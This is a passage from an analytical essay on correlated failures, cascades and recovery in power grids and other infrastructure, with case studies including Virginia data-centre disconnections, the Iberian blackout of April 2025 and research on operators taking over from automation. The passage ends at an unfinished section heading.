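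Both rules were sensible. A line should try to reconnect after a fault, and a data centre should stop relying on a supply that keeps failing. The trouble arose because the two rules acted together and many sites used a similar count of failures.

Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60. Its headline is more dramatic than the official account. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage rose enough to endanger the grid, although operators had to lower the voltage. It was more concerned about the effects of a larger loss of load.

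The losses grew. PJM, which runs the power grid in much of the eastern United States, lists a second event of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. NERC's chief engineer put that loss at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On the morning of 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre load left the grid in Virginia, the largest such loss PJM has had.

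Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. A cable had pulled loose, apparently because someone had not tightened some bolts properly. Dominion's load fell 22% in a minute, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW. Most of the data centres left the grid at the first disturbance, and others followed when the sudden loss of load pushed up the voltage. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, reached 60.092, compared with 60.047 in 2024. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

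Nobody lost control of the grid on any of these occasions. The greater worry is that grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of this much demand. NERC has analysed numerous disconnections of computing loads since 2022, and its *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) states that current planning studies did not predict the losses. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC also found grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre load it evaluated would behave in a disturbance.

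Dominion's measurements help to explain the correlation. Its slides in NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026) describe several load-loss events of 500 to 1,700 MW after July 2024. Some data centres stayed connected throughout a fault, and distance from the fault did not determine which ones did. Sites belonging to the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar voltage dips. The dip was a common trigger, but each site's design and settings determined whether it disconnected.

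The software that made these decisions was part of ordinary protection equipment, even though some of the buildings run AI. The problem also occurs outside AI companies. NERC (2026) has reviewed cases of cryptocurrency mines that reduced their load after faults the grid had cleared normally.

### Refrigerators in October 2026

Attackers can make devices act together on purpose. On the night of 11 October 2026, somebody took remote control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and made them run long defrost cycles, which warmed the food. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that 700 stores were affected. The Paris prosecutor's office said the attack also led to fires, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

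The stores belonged to rival chains, but many used the same kind of controller, connected to the internet so that contractors could check temperatures remotely. Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of the equipment, said most of the affected devices were old models that no longer received security updates. When the first reports came out, including Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*, the attackers were unknown and nobody had confirmed that AI played any part.

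Refrigerators in the shops with exposed controllers failed together in one night, although a year of earlier observation would have suggested that breakdowns in different shops were unrelated. Most shops escaped. Carrefour told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack mainly affected 80 of its 6,000 stores, and the owner of Monoprix put its share at 5%. Presumably the others had different equipment, newer software or no open connection. One manager in Normandy had to throw away €3,000 worth of food, but his refrigerators were working again later that day.

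### Whether machine learning raises the correlation

A default schedule, a fixed frequency limit and a rule for counting dips do not involve machine learning, so these cases don't show whether learned controllers would be more or less alike. There are plausible reasons to expect either.

A learned controller adapts to the equipment it runs, whereas a thousand fixed timers set to 6:00 would all still be set to 6:00 ten years later. If two plants installed the program from the chiller trials, its daily retraining would give them different models, and they would probably respond differently to the same hot afternoon.

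But controllers that adapt to different buildings may still respond to the same price, weather forecast or supplier update. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) examine households with electric cars and heat pumps on a local power line. Each household minimises its own costs against the same electricity price, so they all draw power in the cheapest hours. In every winter, spring and autumn week of prices, this produced a higher peak in demand than charging at fixed or random times. Adding heat pumps to more homes raised the peak twelve times as much with this optimisation as without it.

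Scheduling against a known price does not require machine learning, so the result is evidence more about optimisation than about learning. Learning could strengthen the effect if it helped each home find the cheapest hour more accurately. A less accurate program that often picked the second-cheapest hour would spread the load.

The same point applies to mistakes. Suppose each building forecasts its own demand, and write the error of building $i$ as

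$$e_i = c + u_i$$

where $c$ is a mistake that every building shares, perhaps because they all use one weather forecast, and $u_i$ is the building's own mistake. If the two parts are independent, the correlation between the errors of two buildings is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

With 1,000 buildings, a shared variance of 1 and an own variance of 9, the correlation between two buildings' errors is 0.1 and the total error has a standard deviation of about 1,000 units. Suppose a better model reduces the own variance from 9 to 1. The correlation rises to 0.5, but the standard deviation of the total stays at about 1,000 because it comes almost entirely from the shared part, which has not changed.

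Now suppose that the buildings all adopt one company's model, which has a shared variance of 4 and an own variance of 1. The variance of each building's error falls from 10 to 5, but the total error doubles to about 2,000. An owner who tests the product in one building will see only the improvement, while a grid operator will see only the larger total error. In this invented example, each owner makes a sensible choice, but together the choices make the system worse. Whether real products have this effect depends on how much of their error is shared between buildings, which someone would have to measure at many sites at once.

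Shared errors can also defeat the safeguards inside a single controller. The chiller software acted more cautiously when its neural networks' predictions differed, but networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor may all make nearly the same wrong prediction. A dangerous action can then pass the test meant to exclude it. Starting the networks from different random values does not fix this, because the error is in the data.

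Controllers that learn from one another's effects can also keep moving together instead of spreading out. For example, 1,000 car chargers might each be able to use either of two cheap hours, with software that avoids whichever hour was crowded the night before. If all of them charge at two o'clock on Monday, they all move to three o'clock on Tuesday and back to two on Wednesday. The information about the previous night is accurate, but it doesn't help them avoid crowding because they all respond to it in the same way. If each charger instead had a 50% chance of moving, about 500 would move on Tuesday. The two hours would then be about equally crowded, and hardly any chargers would need to move again.

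Machine learning therefore seems most likely to lower the correlation between controllers' actions where each controller learns from its own equipment and pursues a local goal, such as keeping one building comfortable, and to raise it where many controllers use the same model, forecast or price. Both judgements are based on how the software works, not on incidents on real grids.

### Random delays

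The simplest remedy is to give every device a random wait. Suppose 1,000 homes each need to run a 4 kW heat pump for half an hour in the morning. If they all start at 6:00, they draw 4 MW. If each starts at a random moment between 5:00 and 7:00, about a quarter of them are running at any time after the first half hour, and the load is about 1 MW. The pumps use the same amount of electricity in total, but some homes are warm earlier than they need to be and others later.

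With $N$ devices that each draw power $P$ for a time $d$, and random starts spread over a longer period $T$, the typical load is

$$N P \times \frac{d}{T}$$

The benefit disappears when $d$ is as long as $T$. On a very cold morning, when every pump has to run for three hours, all 1,000 will still be running between 7:00 and 8:00. A random delay removes only the correlation caused by the clock, so cold weather can still make the pumps run at the same time.

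In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home car chargers to have a random delay, of up to ten minutes by default, which the driver can override. Ten minutes is enough to make demand rise gradually instead of suddenly, which gives power stations time to respond, but it does little to lower a peak that lasts for hours.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods for air conditioners and heaters. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, designed an algorithm that lets machines drift back out of step without a central controller or any exchange of messages. They proved that it works for identical machines, and simulations suggested that it also works for mixed ones. *Safe Protocol for Controlling Power Consumption by a Heterogeneous Population of Loads* (2012) describes a way of changing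 thermostat settings that reportedly eliminates the problem completely. Neither result comes from a field trial, and a real utility would also have to deal with old devices that ignore the new instructions.

### Varied settings and gentler responses

Germany's solar retrofit is a better test because it happened on a large scale. FNN's study counted about 315,000 installations that needed new settings and estimated the cost at €65–175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 each. Technicians would have to visit most of them, since they could usually adjust only large systems remotely. The plan left out small systems on family homes and allowed about three years for the rest.

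The study offered several solutions. One was to assign cut-off frequencies at random to different types of inverter (the device that connects solar panels to the grid). If 9 GW of panels were divided equally among ten cut-off frequencies, each step would remove 0.9 GW, well within the 3 GW reserve. Each step would also reduce the surplus, so the frequency might never reach the next cut-off. Another, already compulsory for new systems, was to make each inverter lower its output gradually as the frequency rose. This is better still, because all the panels can then react together without doing harm.

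The law required network operators to carry out the retrofit. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations* (2014) reports that a May 2014 deadline for some 90,000 medium-sized systems slipped because so many operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to cooperate. The retrofit eventually succeeded. According to pv Europe's *No increased blackout risk*, the older systems above 10 kW now switch off at different frequencies. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk* also describes inverters that reduce their output continuously, though it draws partly on the solar industry's association.

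The data-centre problem is following the same course but is at an earlier stage. Dominion now requires large new customers to stay connected through six short voltage dips, the number that occurred in July 2024. In Texas, ERCOT proposed going further by banning any rule that disconnects a site merely because a certain number of dips have occurred. The proposal would also require a site to return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

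Some existing sites could comply just by updating their software. Schneider Electric, which makes backup power systems, described one such update at the NERC conference. The old version waits for one second of stable voltage, then by default takes another ten seconds to return to the grid. The new one returns to 90% of its load within 0.3 seconds of a short dip. Here a shared supplier is an advantage, because one update can correct a fault at many sites without the thousands of visits that Germany needed. A faulty update could spread just as widely, which is a good reason to install updates in batches.

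It is too early to say how well the new rules work. Cooper (2026), who runs a company that supplies the industry, writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open in November 2026. Those sites had therefore not yet been through a fault. The Texas proposal also exempted sites that were already operating, so the most sensitive equipment may stay in use for years.

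National rules are slower. In May 2026 NERC issued a highest-level alert recommending seven actions, but grid companies face no penalty for ignoring them. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to submit binding standards by the end of the year. NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM did not expect minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027, three years after the first large event. In the first two of those years, the largest loss grew from about 1,500 to 3,800 MW.

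### Central coordination

Price signals are an alternative that needs no central controller, but they can push many households into using power during the same hours. Hein and colleagues tested one by adding a grid fee that varied with the time of day. The weekly peak occurred in the hours with the reduced fee in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee, and it kept at least 90% of its height.

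Central scheduling did much better. When one controller scheduled all the households' loads to keep the peak as low as possible, it removed every overload caused by demand. It could not remove a midday summer overload caused by solar panels, because commuters' cars were away from home and could not absorb the power.

The central controller achieves this by making the loads offset one another, which pushes $\rho$ slightly below zero in the formula. But it also gives all the households a new shared cause of failure. If the controller or an attacker sends them all the same wrong instruction, the correlation jumps towards 1. Engineers can keep much of the benefit and reduce the risk by having the controller send only a suggested schedule, while each charger enforces its own random delay and its own limit on how fast its load may change. The delay helps against an attacker only if it is in a part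 of the charger that nobody can change remotely.

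## Do failures spread, and do systems recover?

Devices that share a setting can all fail at once. In a cascade, failures happen one after another, and whether a small fault stays small or blacks out a country depends largely on how many more failures each one causes.

### The branching model

Researchers who study blackouts often use a branching process, a model that mathematicians first developed to study how family names die out. If each failure causes $r$ further failures on average, one failure leads to $r$ failures in the next round, $r^2$ in the round after that, and so on. When $r$ is below 1, the expected total is

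$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - r}$$

If each failure causes $r$ more on average, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 2 failures when $r$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains that the outages always die out eventually when $r$ is below 1. When $r$ is above 1, a cascade may still stop by chance, but it can also grow until nothing is left to disconnect.

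The formula shows how small savings could compound. If four projects each let a grid run a little closer to its limits, and each raises $r$ by 0.1, then $r$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The first project adds half a failure to the expected cascade, while the last adds five, even though both raise $r$ by the same amount. Anyone who used the first project to predict the effect of the last would underestimate it tenfold.

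Real grids seem to be well below these values most of the time. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculates $r$ from records of power-line outages and gets 0.28, so one outage leads to a total of about 1.4. In these records, 26% of events involved more than one outage, and 0.7% involved ten or more. Cascading roughly doubled the chance of more than one outage and raised the chance of more than five about tenfold.

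Large events are more common than the average $r$ suggests. In the records, about one event in 140 reached ten outages. If every event began with a single outage and $r$ were always 0.28, only about one in 2,800 would, on a standard assumption about how the number of outages varies. This is partly because some events begin with several outages at once, but $r$ may also be higher on days when the grid is under stress.

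The branching model leaves out the layout of the network, the flow of power and any action by operators. It also treats all failures alike, although losing a large line usually does more harm than losing a small one. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) offers a more detailed alternative that links two lines if the failure of one tends to follow the failure of the other. The resulting graph differs from the physical map, since rerouted power can overload a line far away. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) defends the simple model on the practical grounds that a rough estimate of cascading is better than leaving it out. None of this work covers repair, and the branching model ends when the failures stop.

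### Spare margin and the size of blackouts

When $r$ is well below 1, very large cascades almost never happen. As $r$ approaches 1, cascade sizes come close to following a power law, in which huge events are rare but not nearly as rare as one would expect. In the simplest version, a cascade 100 times as large is only ten times as rare.

Blackout sizes look roughly like this, and some researchers have concluded that grids drift towards the point where $r$ equals 1. The explanation is partly economic. As demand grows, operators find ways to carry more power over the same lines, and the spare margin shrinks. Then a large blackout frightens people into building more capacity, and the margin recovers for a while. The grid keeps returning to near its limit without anyone deciding to run it there.

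This is the closest existing model of optimisation creating fragility, but it is unproven. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) calls the drift a conjecture and says it is not clear how the process works. Storms that vary enormously in strength, for example, could produce a similar pattern of blackout sizes. The figure of 0.28 is also hard to reconcile with a grid that is always near its limit, though an average over many ordinary days could hide a few very dangerous ones.

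The conjecture includes people responding to the damage. Even if it is right, it predicts occasional large blackouts rather than an unstoppable decline. AI could make the cycle worse if it helped operators use up the margin faster while new lines still took ten years to build. It could also help them see how much margin was left.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power companies need telecoms to run their equipment, and telecoms need power. The branching model can include this with a separate rate for each kind of failure. Let each failure cause 0.5 more in its own network and 0.4 in the other:

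$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, here 0.9, takes the place of $r$. One failure would lead to a total of 2 on average in either network alone, but 10 when the two are connected. A power company that studied only its own lines would measure $r$ as 0.5 and think it had a large safety margin.

Buldyrev, Parshani and Paul made a more drastic version of this argument in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). The 2003 Italian blackout prompted the work, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017). In the model, every node in one network, such as a power station, needs a partner in the other, such as a communications hub. A node stops working if its partner does, or if it loses its connection to the main cluster of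 its own network. Removing a few nodes causes damage that passes back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

If the links are random and each node has $k$ of them on average, the share $S$ of nodes that still work satisfies

$$S = 1 - e^{-kS} \quad \text{for a single network}, \qquad S = \left(1 - e^{-kS}\right)^2 \quad \text{for a coupled pair}$$

Here $e^{-kS}$ is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the main cluster. A coupled node must stay connected in both networks, so the probability of staying connected in one is squared.

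| Average links per node | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 94% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 62% |
| 2.4 | 88% | almost none |
| 1.5 | 58% | almost none |

The coupled pair collapses when the average number of links per node falls below about 2.45, whereas a single network survives until it falls to 1. As the average falls from 2.5 to 2.4, the pair loses only 4% of its links but stops working altogether. This suddenness matters more than the exact threshold, because somebody who had watched the pair cope with earlier losses would have had little warning. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) connects the collapse with the branching model. At the threshold, each failing node initially brings down one other on average.

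Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few highly connected hubs helps a single network survive random failures, but makes two such networks more vulnerable when they depend on each other.

Real infrastructure does not fit several of the model's assumptions. Telephone exchanges have batteries, a power line can carry current after its data link has failed, and many machines do not depend on any single other machine. Repair crews also start work while the damage is still spreading. The influence-graph research gives another reason for caution, because it found that power failures do not spread only between neighbours on a map. The model shows that two networks can be much weaker together than either looks alone, but its threshold is not a forecast for any real country.

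### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is a better guide to how a modern grid fails. It cut off 55 million people and more than 30 GW of demand, according to *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026), and was the largest in Europe since the Italian one. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated it for ten months. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Most large blackouts begin with overloaded lines or too little generation.

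Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence almost second by second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation goes with it. |
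| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the whole system collapses. |

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 MW would absorb only 12 while producing 60 MW. When a plant disconnected it absorbed nothing, so the voltage rose further, past the level at which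 other plants disconnected. Each of the three large losses was bigger than the one before, so $r$ in the branching model had risen above 1.

The grid had very little voltage margin to stop the failure from spreading. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, and some were set to disconnect earlier. Several conventional power stations supplied the required voltage support less than 75% of the time. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, and neither the grid operator nor the local network companies could monitor or control most of them.

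The emergency systems worked as designed, but they were built to handle falling frequency, not excessive voltage. They disconnect customers, which can push the voltage even higher. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Extra spinning machinery, which slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept the two countries synchronised with the rest of Europe.

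### Fast relays and slow switches

Neither the panel's briefing nor ENTSO-E's public summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, lists AI among the causes. Ordinary protection equipment with fixed thresholds disconnected the generators. An attack also looks unlikely, since ENTSO-E's chair said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings pointed to one (The Sun Malaysia).

Several owners had no fault records, and the panel could not explain every disconnection, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). The US Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that published reports had not documented which software tools the Spanish control room used. None of this is evidence that AI was involved. But if rooftop systems ran software that retrained itself, investigators would need to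 know which version of the model each device had at 12:33, and owners who kept no fault records would be unlikely to have recorded that.

Too little automation was part of the problem. Spain controls voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and that staff connect or disconnect by hand. Operators had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage dip. At 12:32, 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Relays disconnected power plants in a fraction of a second, while operators needed minutes to connect reactors, so there was no equally fast automation to hold the voltage down. The panel now wants grid operators to automate the reactors. More automation would probably have prevented the blackout, which is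 evidence against the view that automation itself is the danger.

The parties also dispute who should have provided more margin. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Aelec, which represents the large utilities, blames the operator Red Eléctrica for running the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional power stations with heavy spinning machines). EPRI also found that the number of units scheduled to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025, though two of the utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for its review. Red Eléctrica (2026) replies that the panel did not list its scheduling among the causes, and that every analysis showed the system met the security criteria in force.

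Red Eléctrica's answer is not very reassuring even if it is right, because a grid can pass all its checks and collapse within the hour if nobody thought to check for a fast rise in voltage. Bialek attributes the blackout to overlooked interactions between the power swings and voltage stability, which is close to what Perrow meant by a normal accident. Running more power stations would have cost money, so the blackout also looks like the conjectured drift towards the limit, but this does not establish that anyone cut the margin to save money.

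### How the grid came back

A grid is hard to restart after a total blackout because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few that don't, often hydroelectric ones, in a procedure called a black start. Each station first supplies a small separate area. Operators gradually enlarge these areas, keeping generation and demand equal, until they can connect them. In Spain, operators also drew power from France and Morocco.

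Portugal's grid was fully restored by 00:22, just under twelve hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission network by about 04:00. By 07:00, 99.95% of demand in Spain had been restored, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). A commentator at the MIT Energy Initiative, whose parents in central Madrid waited twelve hours for power, called that quick for such a large blackout.

The recovery was less smooth than the times suggest. Black starts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Some of the stations in the plan were unavailable. Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, inspected nine hydroelectric stations afterwards. It called the recovery "swift and effective", but found that no one had ever comprehensively tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination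 failures*).

For the question of control, the restart matters more than the collapse. Nobody could have stopped the cascade between 12:32:57 and 12:33:24, so people did lose control of the grid for about half a minute. But they could then decide which stations to start and which districts to connect, and no machine prevented them. Later they obtained many of the records, identified the settings that had failed and proposed new ones. A blackout that ends within a day is a severe accident, and this one presumably did great harm, but it does not meet the definition of losing control. If anything, it is evidence that people can recover an entire national system after losing it.

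One recovery is limited evidence, because supply can return before anyone has corrected the weakness behind the failure. The panel noted that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and its new recommendations are voluntary. People do learn from blackouts, but the lessons don't always reach other countries. In August 2019, a disturbance in Britain cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, reviewers then called for closer checks on whether power stations deliver the services they are paid for. Spain seems to have had a similar problem six years later.

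### What would make recovery fail

The simplest reason for a restart to fail is broken equipment. The relays that caused the Iberian cascade also protected the generators and transformers from the high voltage, so they could be switched back on. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace. After Hurricane Maria wrecked Puerto Rico's power lines in September 2017, some customers waited about eleven months for electricity. Even that delay was due to a shortage of working lines, money and crews, not a loss of control over machines. Bad software would have to defeat the independent protection at many sites to cause damage on this scale.

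A restart also needs power to begin with. If each of nine black-start stations had a 30% chance of being out of action, independently of the others, all nine would be unavailable only about once in 50,000 attempts. The risk is much greater if several could be put out of action by a shared cause, such as a drought, a faulty update or maintenance in the same week. Optimisation could do real harm here, because being ready for a black start earns nothing on an ordinary day. Software that schedules maintenance for the cheapest weeks might therefore take several stations out together unless someone had set a limit. The CNMC has asked Red Eléctrica to prevent such overlaps, and people could impose the same rule on software.

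Neighbouring grids can also help a failed grid restart. Red Eléctrica (2025) called the connection with the rest of Europe crucial to the recovery, but ENTSO-E's chair said that doubling the connection's capacity would not have made recovery any faster. Both may be right, since the first line from a working grid can restart a failed one, and a second adds less. This help would be lost if a blackout took down the neighbouring grids as well.

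Telecoms are the clearest case of one network delaying another's recovery. The grid operators' own communications kept working, but voice systems failed at local network companies and power stations, which slowed the restart. Recovery is therefore faster if crews can finish before the phones' backup batteries run out. For example, if crews restore 5% of demand an hour while the phones work and 1% an hour when they don't, 24 hours of battery lets them finish in 20 hours. With 8 hours of battery, they have restored only 40% when the phones fail, and the rest takes another 60 hours. In practice the delay would be shorter, because phones come back in the districts that have power again. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of independent voice communication for grid operators and important generators.

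Waterworks need electricity for their pumps, and many power stations need water for cooling, so in a longer blackout each could delay the other's recovery once tanks and reservoirs ran low. The Iberian blackout was probably too short to test this well. It did disrupt railways, traffic lights and telecoms, and according to a CNMC (2026) press release, the regulator's report includes recommendations for other sectors that depend on electricity.

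Small automated devices already made the restart harder. Operators struggled to keep some islands stable because they could not control the renewable generation inside them. For example, a hydroelectric station might be supplying 25 MW to a town when the town's rooftop solar detects a normal voltage, reconnects automatically and produces 30 MW. The station cannot absorb the extra 5 MW, so the frequency climbs and the island collapses again. Each household that adds solar would make this problem slightly worse without noticing. This is probably the blackout's best example of many harmless devices combining to reduce people's control. The expert panel recommends rules for when solar generation may reconnect during a restart, and the problem seems manageable as long as the equipment can implement them.

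A blackout would become a permanent loss of control only if people were unable to remove one of these obstacles for years, despite having every reason to try. That is hard to imagine for a power grid whose parts are still intact or replaceable, but the living systems that worry Galaz and colleagues have no equivalent of a black start.

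## Can people still take over from the automation?

Total blackouts are so rare that nobody gets regular practice at ending one, yet operators in Spain and Portugal restarted their grids within a day. As automation takes over routine work, there are more tasks that people do only when something has gone wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Her central point was that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more may depend on the person who has to step in when it fails.

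### Bainbridge's argument

Designers may automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but they leave operators every task they cannot work out how to automate. The operators' job is then usually to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth. An operator who has spent years only monitoring the automation may be a beginner again. Operators also tend to have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than running it on an ordinary day.

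Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

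Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks, for example, the controller may keep the pressure normal by speeding up the pump until it reaches full speed.

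Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. This loss of skill could go unnoticed for years. Suppose a plant stops manual operation, careers last 30 years and staff are spread evenly across career stages. After 15 years, half the staff have never run the plant by hand, but a random shift of four still has a 94% chance of including someone who has. After 25 years the chance is 52%, and after 30 it is zero.

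Her remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because they give people the least practice. The paper relies on reasoning supported by older experiments, and it doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. The rate probably varies a lot between tasks such as starting a pump and balancing a chemical reactor.

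### Authority, understanding, skill and time

An old CBS News report describes how the New York Power Authority was adding AI to a large plant near Niagara Falls. Rob Lee, who had led the US military's investigation of a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, warned that operators might depend on AI so much that they forgot how to do their jobs. The authority's president replied that people still stood between the information and the actions. That doesn't answer Lee's concern, because operators can keep the authority to act after they have lost the skill to do it well.

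To take over, operators need authority, which here means permission to override the software and a switch that works. They also need to understand what the plant is doing, have the skill to run it, and have enough time to act.

In February 2020, an American gas company had the authority to run its pipeline but not the understanding, because ransomware had disabled the screens its operators watched. The attack didn't reach the controllers, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says the company never lost control. The company still shut the pipeline for about two days because staff could no longer see what was happening, according to the Substack newsletter nathanhammer, which draws on official documents. The operators in the Spanish control room knew how to connect the shunt reactors, but they didn't have time because the cascade was over in half a minute.

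People can take over in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

Suppose a town's water tank is full, with six hours of supply, when the pump controller fails. Staff need half an hour to notice, an hour to find the fault, and two hours to reach the station and start the pump by hand. The total is three and a half hours, so the water keeps flowing. If they are out of practice and everything takes twice as long, they need seven hours and the town runs dry. Optimisation can have the same result by leaving staff less time. If the software keeps the tank half full to save electricity, they have three hours, which is too little even for a practised crew.

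Law can grant authority more easily than the other three. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to interpret a system's outputs, override them and stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on automation. A company can meet the override requirement by installing a button, but keeping someone alert for eight hours a night is much harder.

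### Operators with AI advice

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has an AI tool called GridOptions in its control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. GridOptions looks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and offers several remedies, with evidence for and against each. The designers hope this will discourage people from simply accepting or rejecting one answer. Operators make all the decisions and carry them out themselves.

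Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks without failing any, although some needed help. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. These results show that the tool is easy to use, but the test included no bad advice, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not show whether operators would catch it. The test also did not compare how well operators managed without the tool before and after they got used to it.

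The operators sometimes skipped the last screen, which lists the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. They presumably learned at least some of these actions before they had the tool, whereas a future recruit might know them only from that screen.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and had to take over when an automatic controller or a valve failed. They were divided into groups with different kinds of support, and the analysis covers 87 of them. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. People whose system filtered out the less important alarms were significantly less likely to let the reactor reach its critical temperature alarm than people who saw every alarm. In the two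 easier scenarios, the filter made no significant difference to the error rate.

The experiment suggests that good displays can make up for some lack of experience. But it doesn't measure deskilling (the loss of a skill through disuse), because the students had no skills from years of practice to lose.

There is some evidence that people fail to notice when a machine gets worse. *CRiDiT* (2026), which presents a testbed for comparing people's trust in an AI system with how much the system deserves it, recorded 25 occasions on which the system became less trustworthy. On 16 of them the person's trust did not change, and this happened with both experts and non-experts. Twenty-five events are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result fits Bainbridge's view of monitoring.

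*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites several similar warnings that air traffic controllers may lose skills if an AI agent runs their sector and they only supervise it. These warnings are predictions about a future arrangement. The best measurements of how experienced people perform without AI after getting used to it come from medicine.

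### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

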